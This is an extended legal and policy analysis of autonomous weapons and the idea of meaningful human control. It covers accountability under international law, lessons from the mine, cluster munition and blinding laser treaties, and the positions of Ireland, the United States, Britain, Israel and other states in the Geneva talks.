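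Shany and Shereshevsky base their own argument on a person's freedom to hold fire. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey IHL better than people do, and object to them anyway. IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not require them to. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that an autonomous weapon would systematically use all the force the law allows. When George Orwell was fighting in Spain, the law allowed him to shoot a half-dressed enemy soldier who was running along the top of a trench. He didn't, partly because the man was holding up his trousers with both hands.

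That last claim is too strong, since a commander can program a weapon with stricter rules than the law's, such as a rule to spare retreating soldiers. But such rules cover only the cases somebody thought of in advance, which would not have included the trousers.

The argument also covers only enemies whom somebody can see, and artillery crews rarely see the people they kill. Shany and Shereshevsky think decision-support systems differ importantly from autonomous weapons with respect to dignity, presumably because a person can still refuse. This seems to overstate the difference in the case of the man with the list of forty locations, who can refuse but has only a location and a score to go on, neither of which would move him to pity.

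Critics of autonomous weapons often cite the Martens clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people in cases that treaties don't cover remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Temple Law School's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)* reports that Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, invoked the clause against removing human decision-making from the loop.

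Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause can prohibit a weapon by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. A government can also reply that IHL already covers these weapons, so the clause does not apply. Nobody has an agreed way to measure public conscience, and a majority that opposes such weapons in a poll might support them if told they would save its own soldiers. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate a rule but is a poor substitute for one, and the ICRC deliberately leaves it out of its analysis of the targeting rules.

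### Who answers for a strike

Suppose a munition designed to hit radar trucks destroys a school bus. Whether the officer who launched it committed a war crime depends on what he intended and knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a person generally must intend a result or be aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If the officer used the munition to attack the bus, he is guilty. He is probably also guilty if he knew that it mistook buses for radar trucks and that buses would be passing all afternoon.

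If he knew only that there was a one-in-ten chance of such a mistake, he is probably not guilty under the Rome Statute. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that "wilful" attacks on civilians include reckless ones, so he might be guilty under that lower standard. If he had no reason to expect the mistake, he committed no crime, just as he would have committed none if an ordinary bomb's guidance had failed.

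Command responsibility does not easily cover an autonomous weapon's errors. It makes a superior liable for crimes by subordinates under his effective control, which in this doctrine means that he was able to prevent or punish the crimes. He must also have known or had reason to know of them, and failed to take reasonable measures. A machine has no criminal intent and nobody can punish it, so its error is not a subordinate's crime. The doctrine still applies when a superior lets his operators use the weapon unlawfully.

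Human Rights Watch argues that it would be hard to convict an operator for the unpredictable actions of a machine he cannot understand, or to sue the machine's programmers. The German research institute GIGA adds that legal responsibility falls on the commander who authorises deployment, but that no single commander can account for everything that developers, manufacturers and others contributed.

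Defenders of the existing law have a good reply on unpredictability. The ICRC compares using a weapon to blind firing if the user cannot sufficiently understand or predict its effects, which makes the attack indiscriminate. On this view, the officer violates the law by launching the weapon, and he cannot defend himself by saying he did not expect what it did. However, not every violation of IHL is a war crime, and the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack, so a prosecutor would still have to prove what the officer knew.

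States are responsible as well. Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict liable for all acts of its armed forces, so a government can hardly deny responsibility for a weapon that its soldiers launched. Victims do not need to prove criminal intent, but they must show that the strike broke a rule, and they seldom have a court that will hear their case.

The gap also exists for weapons operated by people. In October 2015 an American gunship crew attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US investigators blamed human error and equipment failures. The military disciplined sixteen people but prosecuted none for war crimes, because it considered the attack unintentional. Autonomous weapons might make such outcomes more common, since in a larger share of wrongful strikes nobody would have meant to hit the victims. Legislators could address this by making reckless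 deployment a crime, with or without a clause on control. So far states have agreed on more general principles, which, according to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, call for humans to retain responsibility for decisions on using weapons across the weapon's whole life cycle. This wording does not specify which humans are responsible.

### The moral crumple zone

Legal blame can also fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its builders. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to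 take over without understanding what the aircraft was doing. Much of the public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

The officer whom a US Army board wanted to reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown fits her description well. He had done what the Army trained him to do. The man with the list could be blamed in the same way. A criminal court would probably acquit him, because he never intended to hit a civilian. But a disciplinary board or the press may still blame him despite his lack of intent, and he may blame himself.

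This is a reason to be suspicious of rules that require a human in every attack but don't specify what that person must be able to do. Such rules close the responsibility gap only on paper, by naming someone to hold responsible. Trabucco writes that operators in some ways have the least control of anyone in a weapon's life cycle, so a rule that places all responsibility on them doesn't assign it in proportion to control. A fairer inquiry would examine what each person, from the developer upwards, knew and could have changed.

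### Force outside war

Police may lawfully kill in fewer circumstances than soldiers. In war, a soldier can lawfully shoot enemy combatants because of their status, even while they are asleep. Police are bound by human rights law, which requires force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and UN principles from 1990 allow them to kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Human Rights Watch argues that autonomous weapons would fail this test.

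The target profile is the difficulty, because it describes a kind of target, and in peacetime there is no kind of person whom the police may shoot on sight. A man with a knife may be a murderer, a cook on his way home, or someone in a mental health crisis who will put the knife down if an officer talks to him for ten minutes. Whether force is a last resort depends on what the police have already tried. A machine has no life to defend and can wait longer than a frightened officer, but that is a reason to send a robot controlled by a person, who can use the extra time to talk.

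Human rights law may matter in war too. The UN Human Rights Committee, in its General Comment 36 on the right to life, warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. Shany and Shereshevsky find more support for a control requirement in human rights law than in IHL. IHL normally prevails on the battlefield because it is the more specific body of law, but they suggest that human rights law could take precedence on a concern that IHL's drafters did not anticipate. Governments that think IHL alone governs targeting will resist this argument.

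The two bodies of law also overlap when soldiers do police work, for instance at a checkpoint in occupied territory or during a riot. The stricter test would apply to an autonomous gun there whenever the soldiers were keeping order rather than fighting an enemy. The CCW applies to armed conflicts, not to riots or similar disturbances, so a protocol to it would not by itself restrict what a police force may buy.

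## What earlier weapons treaties show about definitions

In earlier treaties, states had to decide exactly which mines, cluster munitions and lasers to forbid. Each definition determined which weapons armies destroyed, altered or kept. Two of these treaties covered weapons that react to a target by themselves, although neither uses the word "autonomous".

### Mines and the person who sets them off

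The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The definition, reproduced in Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mine*, covers mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", which means that the victim sets off the weapon.

Under this wording, the same mine can be legal or banned depending on whether a person decides to set it off. A Claymore mine throws fragments in one direction, and according to Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type and OZM-72 Command-Detonated Mines* (2006), such mines often come with the means to fire them either electrically or by tripwire. A soldier who watches a path and detonates the mine when an enemy patrol appears has complied with the treaty, but if he stretches a tripwire across the path and leaves, he has used a banned weapon.

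A tripwire is cheap and easy to attach, so the parties had to work out how to enforce that distinction. The chairs of their regular meetings urged them to remove the means of victim activation permanently, instruct their troops on the law, and report voluntarily on the mines they kept. Some states altered their mines to accept only electric detonation, and others destroyed the tripwire assemblies and their blasting caps. Several states applied the same distinction to the OZM-72, a mine that jumps into the air before it explodes, and Belarus decided to convert more than 200,000 of them. Human Rights Watch (2007) reported that Bosnia and Herzegovina was destroying nearly 15,000 Claymore-type mines as a humanitarian measure, though the treaty allowed it to keep them.

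The weak point was reporting, because states have no duty to report weapons outside the definition. Human Rights Watch's *Claymore-Type Mines* (2004) could not establish the position of 68% of the parties, and three years later more than 90 of them had still declared nothing. Many of these states had said that they held no anti-personnel mines, but a government that held Claymores could truthfully say that because the definition did not cover them.

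The boundary also depends only on who triggers the mine. A soldier may fire it at a shape in the dark, or because a sensor beeped, and the explosion is still lawful under this treaty. Article 36's complaint that control must mean more than pressing a button applies here too. The rule has worked tolerably well for Claymores, probably because a soldier who fires one, unlike the man with the list of forty locations, is usually close enough to see what he is firing at.

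Mines designed for vehicles fall outside the ban, even if they have an anti-handling device. Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* quotes the treaty's definition of such a device as one that activates when someone tries to tamper with or "otherwise intentionally disturb" the mine. But a fuse cannot detect intent, and an enemy engineer lifting the mine may move it by the same few centimetres as a child tripping over it. A device sensitive enough to go off when the child trips arguably falls outside the exception, but its owner can say that it was meant for the engineer.

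Canada closed one gap in the treaty's definition when it wrote the treaty into its own law. Its *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to be exploded by a person's presence, proximity or contact. A soldier who adds a tripwire to a mine built for command firing therefore can't argue that the mine's original design makes it legal.

### Cluster munitions and the reward for machine selection

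The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each. These weapons hit wide areas and leave unexploded submunitions that can kill people long afterwards. Article 2(2)(c) exempts a munition that meets all five of these criteria:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kg;
- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
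- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down.

The Swedish-French 155 BONUS artillery shell shows what the third criterion means in practice. Above the target area it releases two submunitions, which spin as they fall and scan the ground with infrared sensors and, in the newer version, a laser. Each can search 32,000 square metres in less than four seconds, rejecting objects too high, too low or too wide for its target profile. If a submunition finds a match, it fires a metal slug into the top of the vehicle at more than two kilometres a second. If it finds none, it destroys itself. The usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the submunition because it selects the vehicle within the area the gunner chose.

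In *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions*, Jenzen-Jones (2021) tested five such weapons against the criteria. He is an arms specialist who runs a technical consultancy, and the verdicts are his own, not a treaty body's.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 155 BONUS (Sweden, France) | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SMArt 155 (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| M898 SADARM (United States) | 2 | 13.6 kg | Yes |
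| CBU-105 (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | No |
| RBK-500 SPBE (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | No |

In all five weapons, each submunition detects and engages a single target, so the number and weight of the submunitions determine which weapons pass. BONUS and SMArt come from countries that joined the treaty, while the two weapons that fail come from countries that stayed out, which may not be a coincidence.

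The exemption is an awkward precedent for supporters of human control. In 2008 the concern was weapons that hit everything in an area, and letting a machine select a single vehicle seemed to help solve that problem. A treaty on human control would aim to restrict that same selection. The two positions are compatible, because a weapon exempt from one ban can still be restricted by another rule. But a government that owns such shells can fairly say that more than a hundred states have already agreed to exempt them.

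The third criterion also does not require the "single target object" to be military. Jenzen-Jones reports that older models still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A submunition that finds and destroys one delivery van has still engaged a single target object.

He also cites critics who regard the limits on number and weight as arbitrary, since neither can be shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or reduce the danger from duds. That seems a little harsh on the limit on number, which caps how many attacks can follow from one shot. But the cap applies to each munition, so an army that fires twenty BONUS shells releases 40 submunitions, as many as one CBU-105. By Jenzen-Jones's reckoning, the same submunition is illegal in a Russian bomb that carries fifteen but legal in a rocket that carries five. No criterion concerns the accuracy of the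 carrier either, so the CBU-105 fails although he considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons.

### Lasers "specifically designed" to blind

States negotiated Protocol IV to the CCW, adopted in October 1995, in the same forum where they now discuss autonomous weapons, and under the same pressure for consensus. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether that is their only combat function or one of several.

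In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996), an ICRC lawyer who followed the negotiations closely, describes how the delegates arrived at that wording. In 1994 Sweden proposed banning the use of lasers against people "with the intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the device. Both proposals would have covered the misuse of an ordinary military laser. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers routinely use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and that a soldier who blinded someone by accident might face a war crimes charge.

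As late as January 1995, the United States opposed any protocol on blinding lasers. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* quotes its delegate's view that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". That September the Pentagon changed its policy and proposed the words "specifically designed". France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any blinding laser that had a second use. The Americans said that a laser was covered even if blinding was only one of its functions. The ICRC argued that a prohibition should not rest on an ambiguous word, and persuaded the delegates to write the American explanation into the text. Otherwise, they might have discovered the disagreement only after signing. States have been less careful about defining "meaningful" and "appropriate".

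The final wording still allows armies to use laser rangefinders and target markers, lasers that dazzle temporarily, and lasers aimed at optical equipment. Blinding someone as a side effect of such use is not a violation, though states must take feasible precautions, including training, to avoid it. The protocol bans the transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, because several delegations thought that a production ban would need verification and that there was no time to negotiate it.

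Dazzling lasers are hard to separate from blinding ones because, as Doswald-Beck points out, any laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one. She also argues that nobody could honestly call the blinding of a soldier who is looking through binoculars incidental to an attack on optical equipment, because the laser does nothing to the binoculars. The treaty text does not settle whether such an injury counts as incidental.

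When a ban depends on what a weapon was designed to do, much of the evidence is what its maker wrote about it. In 1995 the Chinese company Norinco was selling a portable laser with a leaflet that advertised its power to injure an enemy's eyes. The makers of an American rifle-mounted laser described it more carefully, as a way to detect and jam optical and fire-control systems, though it could blind permanently at up to a kilometre. The United States could probably have defended keeping it under the protocol's wording alone, but the Pentagon cancelled it, and Norinco seems to have withdrawn its product. Doswald-Beck concluded in 1996 that states were following the protocol's general purpose and not exploiting its exceptions. That is encouraging, but states may show less restraint with autonomous weapons, because far more armies have a use for them than had much use for blinding lasers.

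### A promise about nuclear weapons

The commitment on nuclear weapons is the vaguest. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it did not define control. The two governments do not appear to have published an agreed definition since.

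Suppose early-warning software reports incoming missiles, a second program ranks three possible responses, and a president has six minutes to choose one. A human makes the decision, so the commitment is met, but he may have no way to check the warning and no time to think of a fourth response. The statement covers the decision but not the information behind it, where control usually first becomes nominal. It may still reassure each side that the other does not intend to let a machine launch by itself. Both presidents could easily agree to it because it did not require either of them to describe or change how his own system works.

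### Four kinds of definition

The texts above define what they forbid by a weapon's design, its capability, its effect or the human act involved. The differences are easier to see when all four are applied to a hypothetical armed drone with two modes. In the first mode it prompts an operator to confirm each target, and in the second it attacks whatever matches its target profile. In this example, the drafters want to ban attacks without confirmation.

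| Definition by | Earlier example | Does the ban cover the drone? | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Lasers "specifically designed" to blind | Only if its makers intended the second mode for combat | Record a different purpose |
| Capability | Mines "capable of" killing, in Canada's act | Yes, in both modes | Remove a part that is easy to put back |
| Effect | Sweden's "expected result" of eye damage | Only if the attack causes the forbidden harm | Call the harm incidental |
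| Human act | A Claymore fired on command | Only in the second mode | Keep the confirmation but give the operator no basis for it |

A definition based on a weapon's design lets a government judge the weapon before anyone uses it, but the evidence is in files that the maker controls. The company could describe the second mode as a test function.

A definition based on capability is harder to dispute, because engineers can demonstrate what the drone can do. Such wording also appeared in the Geneva drafting of 2026. However, it is broad enough to ban ship defences that can fire without confirmation but rarely do, so the states that own them would refuse to sign. Drafters can narrow the definition with numerical limits, as they did for cluster munitions, but then a manufacturer can build a munition just outside those limits, with nine submunitions of 4.1 kg each.

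Treaty wording based on effects comes closest to the harm that people want to prevent, and new technology does not make it obsolete. But it does little before the harm occurs, because states cannot destroy effects in advance the way they can destroy a stockpile of mines.

A human act is the natural basis for a rule about control, but an army can satisfy such a rule with only nominal control, by keeping the confirmation button and giving the operator two seconds and a score. The Claymore rule avoids much of this problem because soldiers use the weapon at short range, where the person who fires it knows roughly what it is about to hit. The rule's wording doesn't require that knowledge, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would have to require it explicitly.

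Drafters can also combine these approaches, as the better texts do. The Mine Ban definition refers to both the mine's design and the person who sets it off. Canada's definition also covers mines altered or intended to be set off that way. Similar wording for drones would cover an army that bought the drone for its first mode and used it in the second.

### A fuse and a software setting

The comparison with mines is weak on verification. An inspector can pick up a Claymore and see whether it has a tripwire fuse, but cannot tell which mode a drone is in by looking at it. Belarus had to convert its OZM-72s physically and would need new parts to convert them back. Software updates could change the mode of a thousand drones overnight and change it back before an inspection, so verifying the settings is a separate problem.

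However, the fuse is less of a safeguard than this suggests, because most parties never saw inside one another's warehouses and soldiers choose the mode in the field. Landmine Monitor (2022), the research arm of the campaign against mines, listed several types in Ukraine that work either on command or by victim activation. A photograph of such a mine in a crate does not establish whether its owner means to use it lawfully. The Mine Ban Convention has therefore operated for decades with a boundary between lawful and banned mines that depends partly on how a mine is set.

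Some states made the boundary tolerable by physically removing the forbidden option. The equivalent for a drone would be to leave out the target-recognition software or the processor that runs it, not just to switch off the second mode. This is harder than removing a tripwire, because the drone may need the same camera and processor to navigate.

It would also reduce military effectiveness more. A Claymore without its tripwire still does most of what soldiers want from it. A drone that must ask for confirmation may be useless once the enemy jams its link, so its owner has a much stronger reason to keep a mode that doesn't need confirmation. I think this difference in incentives is a more serious objection to the analogy than the invisibility of software.

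### When states leave

No state had withdrawn from the Mine Ban Convention until 2025. According to *Five states' withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to weaken European security* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency TASS, the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect at the end of December 2025 and Finland's on 10 January 2026. Poland's was due to follow on 20 February. All five cited the threat from Russia. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) quotes Landmine Monitor's finding that Poland is moving to acquire almost 15 million anti-personnel mines.

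Ukraine remains a party but announced in July 2025 that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) says that the treaty does not allow this, and that Ukraine has since produced and used new anti-personnel mines, including drone-delivered types.

Better drafting would not have prevented any of this. These governments understood which weapons the treaty prohibited and decided they needed them. They could already lay anti-vehicle mines, which fall outside the ban, as *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes. No definition could bind Russia, China or the United States, which never joined the treaty.

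The treaty still has 162 parties, and 94 countries have destroyed all their stocks, more than 55 million mines in total. The withdrawals are partly a sign that the definition is clear, because a government that wants mines set off by their victims has to leave publicly or break its obligations where others can see. If the treaty had required only "appropriate" human control over mines, Finland could have stayed in, bought the mines and declared its control over them appropriate.

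## How Ireland and other states word the requirement

Ireland has asked for human control over weapons since the early Geneva talks, but it has repeatedly changed the adjective it puts before "control". A strict rule would take away few of its weapons, so it can demand one more easily than the United States or Russia can. It therefore has little reason to be vague on purpose, but its wording is still vague.

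### Meaningful, effective, or both

In November 2014, Ireland (2014) told the CCW parties that the concept of meaningful human control was "essential" and needed deeper study. It thought the decisive question might be whether autonomous weapons were acceptable under the principles of humanity and, if so, on what conditions. It proposed no conditions, but asked for the next experts' meeting to last five days and include documents.

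Five months later, O'Halloran Bernstein (2015), a deputy director at the Irish foreign ministry, told the experts that Ireland's starting position was that weapons should remain under "effective" human control. Later in the speech she called meaningful human control "critical". Cullen (2015), Ireland's deputy permanent representative, repeated much of that speech in November in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, but she changed "effective" to "meaningful" in the sentence about the starting position.

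Ireland (2017) called for "effective and meaningful human control" over all weapons, but in April 2018 Ireland (2018) called for "meaningful or effective human control". The change from "and" to "or" would matter if the two adjectives mean different things, as Boardman and Butcher's definition allows, because "or" would accept control that was meaningful but had no effect. Ireland is very unlikely to have meant this. It described its position as consistent on both occasions, so it was probably using the adjectives as synonyms.

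In the 2018 speech, Ireland gave its fullest definition of effective human control, which requires that a person "makes the command decision to use force against identified target sets" and is responsible for keeping that force within IHL.

This definition treats control as a matter of command, so a pilot who bombs coordinates through cloud doesn't fail it merely because he can't see the target. But "identified target sets" is ambiguous. It could mean six particular vehicles that a drone photographed at dawn or, arguably, every vehicle of the same model in a valley. The narrow reading would bar armies from sending a weapon to search for vehicles that nobody had yet found, while the wide one would allow most loitering munitions to meet the requirement.

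The definition also does not mention information, time or any power to stop the weapon. The man with the list of forty locations might therefore satisfy it, since a superior decided on the strikes, the locations are an identified set, and somebody is responsible. Ireland could reasonably answer that nobody can ensure that force is lawful without knowing something about the targets, so the duty to ensure it includes a duty to find out. But a government with weaker procedures could say that it had met the definition by naming a responsible officer, because the definition does not state what the officer has to know.

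Ireland also suggested in 2018 that a weapon's autonomy is inversely proportional to the human control over it. This is too simple, because limits on area and time improve an officer's control over a loitering munition without making it any less autonomous. An unguided rocket fired into fog has no autonomy, yet its crew may have very little control over what it hits. If drafters took the relation literally, they would go back to limiting autonomy and would need the definition of autonomy that states had failed to find.

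### The decision before the machine

In 2015 Ireland agreed that delegates should discuss the technical characteristics of autonomous weapons, but it wanted them to do so within a debate centred on international humanitarian law and human rights law. The order matters because, if delegates start with the technology, a reluctant state can dispute the definition of autonomy for years before anyone discusses what a commander must do. Starting with the decision to use force lets delegates examine any weapon and look for the person who made that decision.

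Ireland's approach also covers more weapons than the Geneva drafts do. Its statements of 2017 and 2018 refer to "all weapons", which would include a missile that a person fires at a target proposed by software. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The person who fires the missile intervenes, at least formally, so this case would fall under the Irish principle but probably not under a treaty with that scope.

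By November 2017 Ireland had concluded that the principle of human control was not enough to organise a negotiation. It said a working definition was urgently needed and that the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) risked losing its focus without one. Ireland kept its position on control but now also wanted the technical question of definition settled.

Ireland gave a legal reason for human control in 2018, arguing that only human agency in the decision to use force can ensure compliance with IHL. This argument is partly a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and it is much weaker if Jensen is right that future weapons might apply the law as well as people do. Ireland's earlier appeal to the principles of humanity would still apply if software improved, but it is harder to turn into a rule that other governments will accept.

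The reference to human rights law makes policing relevant. Ireland repeatedly raised the use of autonomous weapons in law enforcement between 2014 and 2017. It suggested discussing the issue in the Human Rights Council because the CCW's mandate does not cover law enforcement. Ireland's definition of control would need rewriting for the police, because a commander can order an attack on a set of targets, while the police have to justify force against each person separately. Ireland has not said what the police equivalent of the "command decision" would be.

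Ireland also warned in 2018 that algorithms could acquire social biases from data, including gender bias, and amplify them. It returned to the subject in 2024 in *Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons*, a joint paper with Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Mexico and Panama. The paper appears in *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, a collection kept by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks.

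Human approval may not correct such a bias. If a target profile treats every young man near a rocket launcher as a fighter, an officer who makes the same assumption will approve each strike, even with good video and plenty of time. Ireland's 2018 statement singled out one remedy, gender equality in disarmament policy discussions. That may be right for other reasons, but it is an indirect way to find an error in a target profile. It would be more direct for testers to compare false matches for different groups of people.

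### From a declaration to a treaty

In September 2019 Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, asked whether Ireland would join the 29 countries calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. The government's written answer did not say yes or no (Oireachtas, 2019). The government thought a political declaration was the most likely agreement in the short term. It also saw value in a legal instrument to ensure human control, but saw no consensus emerging for a pre-emptive ban. It wanted to keep working in the GGE because the group included the countries most likely to develop the weapons.

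This was mostly a forecast of what other governments would accept, so it does not show whether Ireland wanted a ban.

The government was blunter in December 2023, when it told the Oireachtas that "Systems that do not incorporate human control must not be developed, deployed or used." The word "incorporate" suggests that engineers build control into the weapon. A munition with an abort button incorporates control in this sense, even when enemy jamming blocks the abort signal. A torpedo with no link to its crew might not, even if the crew releases it where the only ship is an enemy one. The sentence is fairly clear as a rule for designers, but it doesn't cover commanders' choices about area and time.

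In the same answer, the government reported that it had co-sponsored Austria's General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and, in November 2023, endorsed the American political declaration on military AI. Within a few months, Ireland had supported both a voluntary scheme and the main diplomatic effort towards binding rules. These are compatible because a declaration can restrain some behaviour while states negotiate. However, governments opposed to a treaty may cite the declaration as proof that nobody needs one.

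In April 2024, while the Oireachtas was considering the war in Gaza, the Irish government warned that "unconstrained" use of military AI, and the resulting loss of human control, would create unacceptable risks to civilians. The word "unconstrained" implies that Ireland could accept some autonomy within constraints.

In 2025 Ireland openly called for urgent progress on a binding instrument, telling the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the rolling text was a sufficient basis to start negotiating one. A month later, Ireland's *Working paper* (2025) called for binding rules "including through the prohibition of certain systems", without naming the systems. Ireland submitted the paper in writing because procedural business had prevented a general debate at which it could be read out. In the paper, Ireland also criticised "misuse of the practice of consensus".

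Many governments took a similar line. Brazil made the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties, including Ireland, France, Germany and Pakistan. In Brazil's later summary, they considered the rolling text good enough to begin negotiations. In November, a *Working paper* (2025) by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland had the support of 44 states. Neither list includes the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia, China, India or Türkiye.

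### The proposal of seven states

Before the Review Conference of November 2026, Ireland joined Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in a formal proposal. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, describes it as a plan to negotiate a rulebook that would stop machines from killing when no human is in control or accountable, or at least restrict them. Khaama Press, relying partly on Reuters, adds that the seven wanted a legally binding instrument that would prohibit or restrict the weapons. The conference chose a weaker mandate than the seven had proposed.

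The seven could make this proposal without agreeing on a definition of control, which a draft treaty would have required. Brazil says force must always be subject to "meaningful human control and oversight". If oversight means that someone watches the weapon after launch, Brazil requires more than Ireland's 2018 definition, which includes only the command decision and responsibility for the result.

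The general idea had plenty of support. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC counted 163 states behind a General Assembly committee's call in October 2026 to negotiate an instrument. Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries support binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel are among the opponents. Some of the difference may be because an "instrument" can be non-binding.

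Ireland had tried something similar in October 2006, when it joined Austria, the Holy See, Mexico, New Zealand and Sweden in asking an earlier CCW Review Conference to open negotiations on cluster munitions (*Proposal for a mandate to negotiate a legally-binding instrument*, 2006). That conference did not agree either. Governments that wanted a ban then negotiated outside the CCW and adopted their treaty in Dublin in May 2008. Four of the 2006 sponsors were also sponsors in 2026, so they know that states can still make a treaty elsewhere after a proposal fails in Geneva, but that the largest military powers may not join it.

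### The American formula under revision

The United States still requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its delegates oppose a separate standard of human control, partly because they consider it subjective. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* quotes their complaint about an approach that "varies in its implementation depending on the state and its policies". They wanted the text to be based on the existing legal framework.

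Austria replied that the concept of control was already close to IHL. It cited Article 57 of Additional Protocol I and Rule 19 of the ICRC's study of customary law, which deals with control during an attack and the duty to cancel one that turns out to be unlawful. It added that states had introduced new concepts into weapons treaties before.

The American complaint is fair, but it applies at least as strongly to "appropriate", which the directive does not define. An American official could make a good defence of the directive as national policy, since only one government has to know what the word means. But that is also a reason not to put the same phrase in a treaty, where more than a hundred governments would each decide what was appropriate.

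The directive may soon change. The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered an annual review afterwards. That deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum calls for systems that are "robust, steerable, controllable". A controllable machine does what its user tells it, but the user may not understand what he has told it to do. There is no evidence yet that the new directive will drop "judgment" in favour of this kind of language, but if it did, a weapon could meet the requirement even if its operator did not understand his own instructions.

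The version of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026 says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", according to a Bloomberg story on NDTV. It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Both statements can be true, since the Pentagon was describing its present AI rather than what future warfare may require.

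Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, expects that AI may one day determine what to hit. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people must then be confident it will deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". People would base that confidence on the machine's testing and past use, and would not necessarily judge each target themselves. Under the American formula, that could be an appropriate level of human judgement.

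### A contract as a limit

In 2026 Anthropic, the private company that makes the chatbot Claude, tried to set a stricter limit than the directive. It wanted its contract to guarantee that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the company had to allow every use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after President Trump tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for threats of sabotage by foreign adversaries.

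The June memorandum sided with the Pentagon on the general issue. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the memorandum orders the termination of contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The limit set by "any lawful use" depends on what the law requires. The United States does not think that international humanitarian law requires human control for its own sake, so in its view a fully autonomous weapon can be used lawfully. Anthropic's clause would have excluded that use whether or not it was lawful.

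That protection would have been fragile, however, because the military could have bought another company's model, and the parties would have had to define "fully autonomous", which diplomats have failed to do in more than a decade. Critics can also reasonably object to a company deciding how an elected government may fight, though Anthropic can reply that a supplier is free to choose what it sells and on what terms. This dispute is separate from the question of what a commander has to know before launching a weapon.

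### Britain and Israel

In a 2022 policy statement on military AI, Britain required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Britain explained that this could mean supervising the system in real time or setting its operational parameters in advance. It reasoned that a warship under missile attack and a drone over a town need different arrangements, and that IHL already supplies the legal framework.

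"Involvement" is weaker than the "human control" that Lord Astor promised the House of Lords in 2013. The man with the list, for example, is certainly involved. The reference to parameters is also open to Article 36's old objection that every conceivable weapon has some. Britain's best answer is that "context-appropriate" supplies the restriction, because parameters that are adequate at sea may be inadequate in a town. This could work well if someone other than the user assesses the context. If the user's own government does it alone, that government can decide how much the phrase restricts it.

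Israel prefers the term "human judgement". Its delegates argued at the early Geneva meetings that states using the term "meaningful human control" understood it differently. They also pointed out that people exercise judgement throughout a weapon's development, testing, approval and deployment. Israel has argued that autonomy can make attacks more precise and so reduce civilian harm.

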